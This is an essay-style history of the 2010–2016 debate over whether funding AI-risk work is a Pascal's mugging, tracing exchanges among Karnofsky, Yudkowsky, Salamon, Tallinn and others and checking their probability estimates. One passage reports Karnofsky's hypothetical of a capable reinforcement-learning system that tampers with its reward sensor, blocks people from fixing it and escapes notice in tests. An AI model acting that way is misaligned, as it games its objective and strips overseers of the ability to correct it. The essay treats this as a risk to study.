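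Yudkowsky thought the numbers in humanity's actual future were small enough for ordinary evidence to overcome the leverage penalty. He supposed that the reachable universe could support about 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and that its fate depended on the 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived. The penalty puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, as much as correctly calling 226 coin tosses in a row. Human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so if everything is as it seems, a look around the room is enough to convince someone that they live on Earth early in its history.

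Yudkowsky made the same case in the comments under Kaas's essay, where he wrote that affecting 10<sup>50</sup> future lives would require "just 166 bits of evidence". Another reader objected that 166 completely independent bits is a lot to ask of a novel argument. Yudkowsky agreed that "just" was a strange word, and said he had meant that this much evidence could be obtained, unlike the evidence needed for 3↑↑↑3 lives. In *Pascal’s Muggle* he explains that nearly all of the 166 bits come from observing that one is an early human on Earth. Every donor can make the same observation, including those who give to useless charities, so it doesn't show whether a particular organisation's work would reduce the risk.

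## The Pascalian charge against giving to AI risk, 2010 to 2015

Most of this argument was about one organisation, the Singularity Institute. In August 2010, Karnofsky compared donating to it with paying Pascal's mugger, and other critics drew similar comparisons over the next five years. The institute's staff replied that they too thought nobody should pay the mugger, and that they had not asked for money on those terms.

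### Karnofsky's remarks in 2010

The comparison came up in the comments under GiveWell's 2010 post about the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. A reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether people who value total utility could expect any charity for people alive today to match one that achieved even a fairly small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky agreed that, taking the question literally, they could not. But he saw "an enormous gulf" between that and the conclusion that existential risk charities were the best ones to support. He had discussed many ideas for reducing the risk directly, and none had convinced him that it would do more for humanity's survival than everyday good works, which also leave the world with more resources and more capable people.

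He said that a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by even 1 percent would be worth a lot of investment. But it bothered him that the arguments he heard seemed not to depend on any facts. They would have sounded equally good whatever the world was like and whoever was asking for the money.

When Beckstead pressed him, Karnofsky said he could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold, even 1 in 10 to the power of 3↑↑↑↑3. He added that someone who felt confident of a chance above 0.01 percent should reach a different conclusion. So the charge at first described Karnofsky's own state of mind. He did not say the institute had quoted him a tiny probability.

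Beckstead, on the other hand, defended acting on a very small probability. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a billion, and he did not think that giving on that basis meant falling for a Pascal's mugging.

### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

In May and June 2011, a few months before his post on expected value, Karnofsky had a long argument with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited version of their phone call, which Amodei joined, and the emails that followed.

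Tallinn put a double-digit probability on humanity dying in a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), so he was not relying on a tiny chance. AGI means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as people. He said his estimate of the risk gave him the mindset of someone with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if it is not the ideal time to look. He also gave AGI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within two decades. Karnofsky said that this estimate did not sound unreasonable and was not a key point of disagreement.

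Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about whether the institute's work would matter. Karnofsky compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He expected people working with narrower AI systems to overtake the institute's research long before anyone built an AGI. If an AGI did appear suddenly, he expected it to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn compared the institute to people defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that the actions that seemed likely to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off.

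Towards the end, Tallinn tried to restate Karnofsky's position as a probability. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99 percent confident that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent. Karnofsky said the restatement was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He also thought it very possible that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years for reasons nobody could yet foresee.

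Karnofsky then suggested that their differences had more to do with philosophy than with computer science, giving "how to act in consideration of low probabilities" as one example. Tallinn disagreed. He thought their different estimates for the Google Maps scenario were enough to explain why they valued the institute so differently.

Tallinn's diagnosis fits the exchange better. Someone who shared his probabilities could support the institute without any special theory of small chances. He came closest to a Pascalian argument when he said that intelligence was so obviously explosive that the burden of proof lay with anyone who thought the institute's work could not be useful. A donor who accepts that will give to a project until somebody proves it worthless. But Tallinn was talking about a risk he considered large.

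### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on Less Wrong in May 2012, explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the charity. He argued that the institute had ignored the difference between a "tool" AI, which reports the best action it can find, and an "agent", which carries that action out. Agents were the more dangerous kind, he argued, and the institute was encouraging them by preparing to build them. He also thought the organisation had few impressive endorsements or achievements, resisted testing itself and had too high an opinion of its own rationality. He cited the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, out of a budget of $541,080, as a further concern.

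The Pascalian argument took up three short paragraphs near the end. Karnofsky wrote that supporters often told him the institute would be a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success", however weak its arguments and staff might be, because its goal was so important. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his two posts from 2011. He pointed out that the most prominent people associated with the institute, including Yudkowsky and its former president Michael Vassar, also rejected the argument and believed that people should support the institute only if they thought it was a strong organisation with a strong case.

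Most of Karnofsky's other objections would have stood even if the Pascalian argument were valid. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. In the remaining cases, he expected the institute's work to make extinction more likely, because he thought even the most carefully designed agent would probably be catastrophic. If he was right, enormous stakes were a reason not to donate. The appeal to a tiny chance of success works only if success is more likely than harm, which Karnofsky did not accept.

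He considered reducing global catastrophic risks a relatively promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it. He was not much troubled by several familiar doubts about AI risk, such as whether AGI would come soon or be as powerful as the institute believed. If those had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment. He suggested that donors who cared about preventing extinction put their money in a fund for later use.

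Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. In his full reply, he argued that an existential catastrophe would be so great a loss that preventing one should dominate any impartial concern for humanity, and that AI was the most important of these risks. Karnofsky answered that this showed how much good it would do to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. He also thought the institute had to compare well with every charity asking for money, not just with the few other groups working on AI risk.

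Karnofsky suspected that these disagreements came from deeper differences related to Pascal's mugging. Muehlhauser agreed that some of them did, and referred him to the essay Kaas was then writing. Karnofsky had some reason to connect Muehlhauser's argument about stakes with Pascal's mugging, because it left out the chance that a donation would help, though Muehlhauser had not argued that a tiny chance was enough.

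### Eight lives per dollar

The best evidence against the institute is the 2009 Singularity Summit talk in which Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, estimated eight lives per dollar. She urged people to make rough calculations before important decisions and offered one about AI. She concluded, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives", according to a transcript that a reader posted under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). The figure was also on her slide.

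*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a Less Wrong post inspired by the talk, lists the probabilities she multiplied. Its author also made a second estimate for a world in which intelligence is "messy", so that people build AI by experiment and cannot prove much about it:

| | Salamon | "Messy" AI |
|---|---|---|
| People eventually build AI | 80% | 70% |
| Without safeguards, it kills everyone | 80% | 80% |
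| People manage to create safeguards | 40% | 30% |
| Current work is the reason they succeed | 30% | 20% |
| Product | 7.7% | 3.4% |

Salamon took her result as 7 percent and multiplied it by the roughly 7 billion people then alive, which gives about 490 million lives. Dividing that by eight lives per dollar implies total spending of about $60 million, more than a hundred times the institute's 2009 budget. The estimate seems to cover a much larger effort than one small charity, although The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the conference that Salamon closed by calling for people to fund the institute along with AI research. The magazine's reporter guessed that the 7 percent was the chance of the world ending, but it was the chance that current work would save the world.

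A 7 percent chance is not tiny, so Salamon's calculation is not Pascalian. It also did not rely on trillions of future people. Its weakness is that all four inputs were guesses. The Less Wrong post gave only a 20 percent chance to the kind of world in which her numbers applied, which cut her result to 1.4 percent. It also raised the concern that work suited to one kind of AI could do harm if the other kind arrived. A commenter called figures like the 80 percent chance of AI killing everyone "entirely devoid of content".

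Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much. But she also said the bargain seemed robust, and that a slower transition to advanced AI might make it about ten times smaller. Muehlhauser later said he definitely disagreed that it was robust. Salamon came to think the issue was more complicated. She lowered her estimate, though she still thought it high, and said she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

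She had opened the same conference with another talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, in which she argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would destroy humanity in pursuing its own goals unless its designers had taken specific care to prevent this. That talk did not appeal to small chances either. In its 2011 appeal, the institute cited its conferences and papers as reasons to give, and quoted its donor Peter Thiel on how far a small amount of money could go.

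Other Less Wrong users made similar calculations. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* starts from a 10 percent risk from AI and supposes that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30 percent of researchers who were ignoring safety but open to argument. On these assumptions, each dollar lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in a billion. The author calculated that this would save a little over two lives, although 3 in a billion of 7 billion people is 21. Even the lower figure was large enough to make the author "instantly suspicious". Karnofsky had recommended this kind of suspicion, though the author was on the other side of the argument.

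### Yudkowsky's disavowal

In his 2013 reply to Kaas, Karnofsky wrote that many readers of Less Wrong thought a Pascal's mugging was enough to establish that a charity was outstanding. Yudkowsky asked who these readers were. He said he had invented the term to illustrate what he considered a fallacy, and that he was on record telling people who worked on existential risk not to argue from low probabilities of large impacts. If donors can move their money freely, he argued, projects with at least a medium chance of success will always beat long shots. He also thought it was bad reasoning to argue that a probability could be arbitrarily small, because someone who argues that way no longer has to care about the facts.

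A commenter offered Salamon's talk as a counterexample and said that it relied on a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction. That number came from an earlier discussion of her estimate. Saving eight of 7 billion people per dollar is equivalent to about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction per dollar, so spending around $500,000 to double the institute's yearly budget would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing it.

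Before watching the video, Yudkowsky promised to disown its argument on the institute's behalf if it gave no probability of saving the world higher than 1 in 2,000. He said he did not take up long-term projects on odds that low, though he sometimes avoided dangers that unlikely. When he watched it, he found the 7 percent figure and no mention of 1 in 2,000. He did not necessarily agree with the figure. Some of the inputs looked to him as if they had been chosen to sound moderate, and he thought 30 percent for current work might be too low. But he said sane people act on a 7 percent chance of a large payoff, as they do when they start an internet company.

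The two numbers are consistent, because if $60 million buys a 7 percent chance, $500,000 buys about a 1 in 1,700 chance. Yudkowsky thought the effort should be judged by the 7 percent figure, since any contribution to a large effort has only a small chance of deciding the outcome.

His disavowal is good evidence of what the institute's best-known researcher believed, but it does not show that donors gave for the reasons he approved of. Karnofsky's 2013 complaint was also about readers.

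### Nick Szabo and the burden of proof

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, attacked the wider movement in 2012. The Less Wrong post *[LINK] Nick Szabo* quotes his warning against "Pascal's scams", his term for movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. In his example, someone who took a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion at face value would put in almost $1 million worth of effort.

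Szabo's odds were twice as high as those Yudkowsky had called too low for his own projects, so the size of the probability cannot have been the only problem. Szabo said that in real life a low probability estimate almost always reflects poor evidence, whereas the odds in a lottery are well defined. Karnofsky had said something similar in 2010. Szabo also thought that sceptics had no obligation to refute a barely plausible story about a catastrophe or to pay to prevent the catastrophe. Tallinn had told Karnofsky roughly the opposite.

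Szabo confirmed that he meant people who expected a technological singularity, including Robin Hanson. The first person to reply on Less Wrong called this "a terrible misrepresentation", saying that Yudkowsky and others at the institute had rejected Pascalian reasoning and argued that the risks were quite probable. Another reader answered that if so, the institute had a serious public relations problem. A third said that a probable risk was not enough, because the institute's work also had to be likely to avert it.

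One of the institute's defenders proposed a narrower meaning for "Pascalian". An argument would count only if it relied on something that was impossible under a person's model of the world, and that the person gave some probability only in case the model was wrong. The defender put Heaven and Hell in that category. The defender also thought it odd to believe that a danger was real and that no group had any chance of averting it. But even if an organisation has some chance of averting a danger, a donation to it may not improve that chance.

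### Dylan Matthews, Scott Alexander and the zeros

In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews published an article in Vox criticising effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted the article at length and answered it on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

Matthews began with Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> human lives of 100 years each, if people settle other solar systems and learn to run minds on computers. Bostrom had argued that even if this estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup> lives. Multiplying the figures actually gives 10<sup>30</sup>, but the error does not change the conclusion.

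Matthews objected that the probabilities in such arguments are made up. He wrote that giving $1,000 to the institute, by then called MIRI, might lower the risk by 10<sup>−17</sup>, which would save 10<sup>35</sup> lives in expectation, or by only 10<sup>−66</sup> (by Alexander's count of the zeros), which would save practically nobody. Matthews did not believe that anyone understood AI well enough to say which figure was right.

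Alexander replied that it was not 10<sup>−66</sup>, because "nothing is ever 10^-66". He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper blows over his body, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that his lottery ticket has won for the second week running. Alexander's rough probabilities were:

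| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tornado, in any given second | 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| Meteorite | 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| Terrorist bomb | 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| Trump against Sanders | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| A tied election | 10<sup>−2</sup> |
| Two lottery wins in a row | 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| All of them | 10<sup>−65</sup> |

If a donation has a 10<sup>−66</sup> chance of working, this story is ten times more likely than the donation working. Alexander thought Matthews had added zeros until the answer matched his intuition. He also pointed out that the yearly chance of a giant asteroid striking the Earth is well known and far higher than 10<sup>−66</sup>, so anyone who rejected AI risk in this way would still have to address the risk from asteroids.

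Alexander was right that it is very hard to justify a probability that small for something people are deliberately trying to do. However, his comparison applies to the chance that a donation helps, and the expected benefit depends on how far that chance exceeds the chance that the donation backfires. That difference can be as small as 10<sup>−66</sup>, or negative, even if neither chance is tiny. Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that the difference was probably negative for this organisation.

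Matthews's figures also make the donation very hard to reject. With 10<sup>52</sup> lives at stake, $1,000 saves one life in expectation if it lowers the risk by 1 in 10<sup>52</sup>. Almost any positive estimate that a person would naturally suggest is larger than that, whatever MIRI does with the money. Karnofsky had been bothered in 2010 by arguments like this, which would sound equally good whatever the facts were. He also called guesses about the number of future lives "very speculative" in a conversation with Yudkowsky (Open Philanthropy 2014), though he accepted them for the sake of argument.

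Both of Matthews's probabilities are far lower than what people at the institute had claimed. Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar implies that $1,000 lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 900,000, roughly 100 billion times Matthews's higher figure. Alexander said that the AI risk movement agreed that the argument from astronomical stakes was philosophically shaky, and that the movement "neither depends on it nor uses it very often", so he conceded that people sometimes used it.

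### Karnofsky's recollection

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), Karnofsky looked back on the early years of the dispute. He recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had largely agreed with his doubts about the organisation's plans and abilities, but had mainly argued that its goal was important enough to make it the best charity even if it was almost certain to fail. He had therefore thought for some time that Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters, "even though MIRI itself was the source" of the term and had consistently opposed such arguments.

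This is one man's memory of private conversations, but it matches what he wrote in 2011 and 2012. The published record has fewer clear examples. Crowley, for instance, had said only that the expected reduction in risk must be "non-negligible". Supporters may have been blunter in person, or they may have set aside their doubts about MIRI's abilities for the sake of argument, as Crouch had done with Deworm the World's spending.

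Karnofsky also said that what had influenced him most was how few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's ideas, not the Pascalian argument. He had felt unqualified to judge the ideas himself, and had assumed that the experts had strong objections he hadn't heard. He gave up that belief between 2012 and 2015 as he learned more about what AI researchers thought.

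## Open Philanthropy's 2016 case that the probabilities are not tiny

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for the year. He argued that AI had a reasonable chance of transforming the world within 20 years, so a donor could take its dangers seriously without betting on a tiny probability. By then he had also lowered the standard of evidence he expected a grant to meet. This too made AI more attractive to him, but only the argument about probability responds to the charge of Pascal's mugging.

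### The argument step by step

Karnofsky made the case in two posts. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) deals with what AI might do and when, and *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* deals with the dangers and what a donor could do about them. Together they make this argument:

1. AI may bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky called AI that does so "transformative".
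2. The chance that people will develop transformative AI within 20 years is at least 10 percent "with moderate robustness", and at least 1 percent "with high robustness".
3. Transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe, through misuse or by accident.
4. Few people are working to reduce these risks, and few donors are paying for such work.
5. Some useful work is possible now.
6. The stakes are high enough to make this an outstanding cause, even after a large discount for the chance that transformative AI will not arrive soon.

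Karnofsky used "robustness" to mean how well an estimate would hold up under further investigation. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 10 percent or more, and highly confident that the result would be at least 1 percent. Beckstead had reasoned the same way when he and Karnofsky argued in 2010.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is broad. A system would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do to develop a world-changing technology, if it could do most of the paid work of 2016 at about the same cost as people, or if it was itself a world-changing technology, such as a new form of surveillance. It would not have to match people at everything. This breadth raises the probability of transformative AI but weakens the link to catastrophe, because he thought only certain kinds could cause a globally catastrophic accident.

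He worried that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse such AI, and called the potential damage "nearly limitless". He also worried about accidents in which a highly capable system pursues a goal its designers specified badly. One of his examples came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behavior earns the most reward. An Atari-playing system built by the AI company DeepMind received the game score as its reward. A far more capable system with access to the outside world might alter the sensor that reports its reward to always show the maximum, and then prevent anyone from changing it back. Tests might not reveal the problem, because the system would need a lot of real-world data to discover this strategy.

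Karnofsky cited the fact that researchers could already work on problems like this one as part of his evidence that useful work was possible. He had long considered that claim the weakest part of the case. He used to think that AI would change so much before it became transformative that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. By 2016 he thought this objection was much less convincing if transformative AI might be only 20 years away. He also thought that funding such work would get more technically skilled people thinking about the risks, which might help even if the work itself produced nothing useful.

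Karnofsky wrote that the stakes were higher than those of any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had explored, to a degree that "more than compensates for" a discount such as a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". Some of the policy reforms he had considered could themselves be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Unlike Bostrom's argument, neither post counts the people who might live in the distant future.

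### Where the 10 percent came from

Karnofsky began with surveys of experts. He thought the most useful was a 2014 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked prominent AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median year by which the researchers gave this a 10 percent chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave these answers little weight, because he thought most of the researchers had answered off the cuff and might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He also considered when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. They might already have done so, but he thought this was little evidence of what AI would be able to do.

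He relied more on discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three friends who worked in AI. Amodei had written up the mathematics for the 2011 post. He and Olah were at Google Brain, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, according to an Open Philanthropy footnote. The three were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Three other researchers, also early in their careers, joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices.

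The list of problems was not clearly very long, and many of them looked as if they might share solutions. None clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, the researchers' estimates suggested a chance of 10 percent or more.

Much depended on whether AI would advance through many specialised insights or a few general ones. Karnofsky thought deep learning, a general method for fitting complex models to data, was some evidence for the second. It had helped cut the best error rate in a well-known image recognition contest from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below the 5.1 percent of a trained human. In March 2016 it helped a computer win four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Karnofsky saw a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

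### Why he thought this was not a Pascal's mugging

In the background post, Karnofsky acknowledged that he had argued against using arguments that resembled Pascal's mugging to justify spending money on AI risk. He stood by the principle that when people know little about a question, their inability to prove that a probability is very low does not show that it is reasonably high. He then gave four reasons why his forecast was different.

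He had worked hard on the question and felt he had explored essentially every available angle. He would have given a smaller probability if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had estimated lower odds. This answers his 2010 complaint that the arguments he heard did not seem to depend on any facts.

His third reason was that 10 percent was in the range where he felt he could tell probabilities apart. He gave no more than a 5 percent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer, unless AI was the main cause of the advance. Bostrom's Pascal has to distinguish one in a quadrillion from one in 10 quadrillion, and nobody can feel that difference.

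Karnofsky also expected that bringing his estimate below 10 percent would take at least another six to twelve months of work. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because Pascal, who has no way to investigate the mugger's powers, is also unlikely to change his estimate of them within a year.

Karnofsky came close to breaking his own rule when he wrote that he could identify "no solid justification" for a figure below 10 percent. On its own, that statement would put the burden of proof on the sceptic. But unlike the mugger's victim, he also had some positive evidence in his advisers' estimates.

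All four reasons concern the chance that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years. The main post, which makes the case for giving, does not mention Pascal's mugging, and neither do the four footnotes in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The missing numbers

A 10 percent chance of transformative AI is not a 10 percent chance of disaster, and still less a 10 percent chance that a donor will prevent one. Karnofsky put a number on only one part of the argument:

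| Quantity | What Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 |
|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | At least 10%, and more robustly at least 1% |
| Chance that it causes a global catastrophe | No figure |
| Chance of a catastrophic accident | Not "a high overall likelihood" |
| Reduction in risk from Open Philanthropy's grants | No figure |

His remark about accidents took into account the precautions he expected people to take. He added that, given the stakes, the likelihood might still be high enough to matter a great deal, and that he could imagine changing his mind significantly within a year or so. He expected AI progress to be good on the whole.

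If transformative AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrived, Karnofsky's main figure would imply at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within 20 years and causes one. With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and his more robust figure for the arrival of transformative AI, the result would be 1 in 10,000. Neither probability is tiny, but a donor also needs to know how much of that risk a grant would remove, and the posts do not give even a rough range for this.

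When Salamon made a similar calculation in 2009, she filled every gap with a guess. Karnofsky chose not to, which is consistent with his view in 2011 that people should present intuitions as intuitions. As a result, readers can't tell from the posts how small the final probability is, which is the main thing needed to judge whether the argument is Pascalian.

Karnofsky admitted that there were "real questions" about whether worthwhile work existed, but he saw "a reasonable amount of potential" and thought this was enough because the cause was so important and neglected. A reasonable amount of potential is much more than the "any imaginable probability of success" he had objected to in 2011, but he did not say how much more.

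### Why he changed his mind

In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that a 10 percent chance of AGI within two decades did not sound unreasonable. He later wrote that he changed his mind significantly during 2015 about how soon transformative AI might come. But the higher probability can't fully explain why he went from rejecting the cause to making it a priority.

Holden Karnofsky writes in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that the most important change was in how he interpreted experts' silence about MIRI's arguments. Until about 2012, he assumed that every important subject has a community of qualified experts, and that the experts in this case must have had strong objections. His best guess was that they had in mind something like the distinction between tools and agents in his 2012 critique.

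He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have specific objections. He began a brief investigation in January 2014. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a shallow overview, called it plausible that people would build systems able to perform many or even all cognitive tasks this century.

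Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. The book attracted a great deal of praise, though he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him, and none of the AI researchers he came across used his own argument about tools and agents. After hearing reports of a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he decided that there were no strong hidden counterarguments.

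Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. If so, the experts' silence had been little reason to doubt MIRI's arguments. But this did not show that the arguments were right, and he did not read the open letter that followed the conference as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's book.

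Developments in AI also weakened his argument about tools. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and it was hard to see why deep learning systems produced the answers they did. He had known in 2012 that both were possible but had thought them unlikely.

Karnofsky had also come to believe that key staff at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, made little or no use of arguments like Pascal's mugging. They generally expected to be able to argue that their key scenarios had relatively high probabilities, though "relatively high" might mean "at least 1%" or "at least 10%". These figures support Yudkowsky's claim that MIRI did not argue from tiny chances. But like Karnofsky's 10 percent, they are probabilities that a scenario happens, not that a donation changes the outcome.

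### Giving that usually fails

A month before the AI posts, Karnofsky wrote an Open Philanthropy post about what he called hits-based giving. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good philanthropy does, and he was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if its expected value was high enough.

One of Karnofsky's historical examples was Katharine McCormick, the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Another was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving more than a billion lives. He acknowledged that these might be a few successes among a much larger number of failures. He thought this problem was limited, because only a few philanthropists had been as prominent in these fields.

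GiveWell's first criterion for a top charity had been a strong documented track record. Karnofsky now listed several principles that he considered sound elsewhere but unsuitable for finding hits. He wrote that a hits-based funder does not require strong evidence or a high probability of success before making a grant. It also does not defer to experts or expect to be able to justify every decision fully in writing. He argued that insisting on good evidence would mostly lead to ideas that other people had already explored and funded. He still wanted staff to understand a field deeply, look for the best arguments against a grant and admit their doubts.

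Karnofsky had also become less insistent on feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes, make small changes and try again. In 2007 he thought this was by far the best way to find ideas that work, and that reasoning alone was extremely unreliable. Work on AI risk offers little useful feedback, because the event it is meant to prevent may be decades away. Reading history helped change his mind. He was surprised by how much Bell Labs and the US defence research agency DARPA had achieved with little competition or accountability, and by how many of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's opinions, reached by fairly simple logic, later looked far-sighted. He still thought feedback loops were powerful, and that many people in effective altruism gave them too little weight.

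These changes lowered the standard of evidence that work on AI risk had to meet, whatever the probability of an AI catastrophe. A funder who held Karnofsky's 2007 view of feedback could have accepted the 10 percent forecast and still refused to make the grants.

It is also hard to tell whether a hits-based funder is choosing well. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that December, proposed a study of the question. If each of 20 independent grants has a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 12 percent chance that all of them will fail. If each has a 1 percent chance, there is an 82 percent chance that all will fail. Twenty failures in a row are therefore only about seven times as likely for a funder whose grants are a tenth as likely to succeed. For grants to reduce AI risk, even a success may be hard to recognise, since a catastrophe that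 does not happen might not have happened without the grants either.

### Limiting any one view of the world

Open Philanthropy divided its money among several causes rather than giving it all to the one with the highest stakes. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) defended putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews, meaning sets of debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour helping the global poor, another helping farm animals, and another reducing catastrophic risks.

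His main practical argument was that money has diminishing returns. He guessed that giving ten times as much to causes such as AI risk would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in each of nine of them and 5 units in the best one. Spreading the money evenly achieves 9 + 5, or 14 units. Putting it all into the best worldview achieves 2 × 5, or 10 units.

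With these figures, spreading the money evenly is better if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. If it is a thousand times as good, concentrating the money achieves 2,000 units and spreading it achieves 1,009. Karnofsky recognised that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. A donor who accepts Bostrom's estimates of the number of future lives will find a far larger difference than that.

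Karnofsky therefore also needed a reason not to take such differences at face value. He noted that some people would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99 percent likely to be misguided, because the stakes would be so high if the arguments were right. He thought these people left themselves no realistic way to change their minds. His own approach to uncertainty was closer to cluster thinking, and he tended to see the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value".

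He also made an ethical argument. If people with different values had to agree on how to spend money before learning who would have it, they might agree that a very rich person should support everyone's most important causes until returns diminish. Coefficient Giving still divides its money among worldviews largely by how credible it finds each one. In *Worldview Diversification*, it accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

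Like cluster thinking, this policy keeps a funder from committing its whole budget because of one extravagant argument. But whether AI risk deserves a share of the budget still depends on how plausible the case for it is.

### The 2016 case by the standards of 2011

The blog post *Error Adjusted Expected Value* (2011) welcomed Karnofsky's 2011 post as support for an old suspicion. It argued that a subjective guess at the chance that some futuristic technology will destroy the world should count for less than a well-established chance of an asteroid strike. Karnofsky's 10 percent estimate falls between the two. It came from about a year of inquiry, but nobody can count past transformations by AI the way astronomers count asteroids.

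GiveWell had told donors in 2011 to start from a prior. Karnofsky gave part of the basis for one on the arrival of transformative AI when he pointed out that two changes of this size had occurred in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. Two in 10,000 years implies a 0.4 percent chance in any 20-year period. If such changes now come about once every 300 years, the chance is between 6 and 7 percent. Reaching the forecast of 10 percent from 0.4 percent would require evidence that multiplied the odds by 28, but reaching it from the higher figure would require hardly any. The forecast is therefore not extravagant by this standard.

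The 2011 prior, however, was about how much good an action does. The 2016 posts don't estimate how much good a grant would do, so there is no estimate for the prior to adjust. In the 2011 model, a claim of enormous value counts for less as the claimed value grows, unless the support for it grows too. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is some support for the claim that AI could change the world enormously, but it isn't evidence of how much safer a grant would make that change.

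Karnofsky did better at following his rule that more demanding actions should have more evidence behind them. At first he committed mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy, and he promised a formal review in about a year. He had also complained in 2011 that donors who relied on rough calculations would see no reason to pay for sceptical inquiry, and in 2016 he looked for critics before making large grants.

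Another of Karnofsky's tests was how much of the variation among estimates came from error. He found "very large differences of opinion" about the size of the risk among the people he talked to about AI accidents. They were all estimating the same risk, so their differences had to come from error. By his 2011 argument, a donor should adjust any one of their estimates heavily toward the prior.

He had also criticised rough calculations for giving charities no reason to be open about their work. But his own forecast relied on many undocumented conversations, and he said it was unrealistic to aim to convince outsiders. In December 2016 Open Philanthropy added that it would worry less about a grant's cost-effectiveness if the grant helped it build knowledge or capacity. That may be sensible for a new field, but it makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

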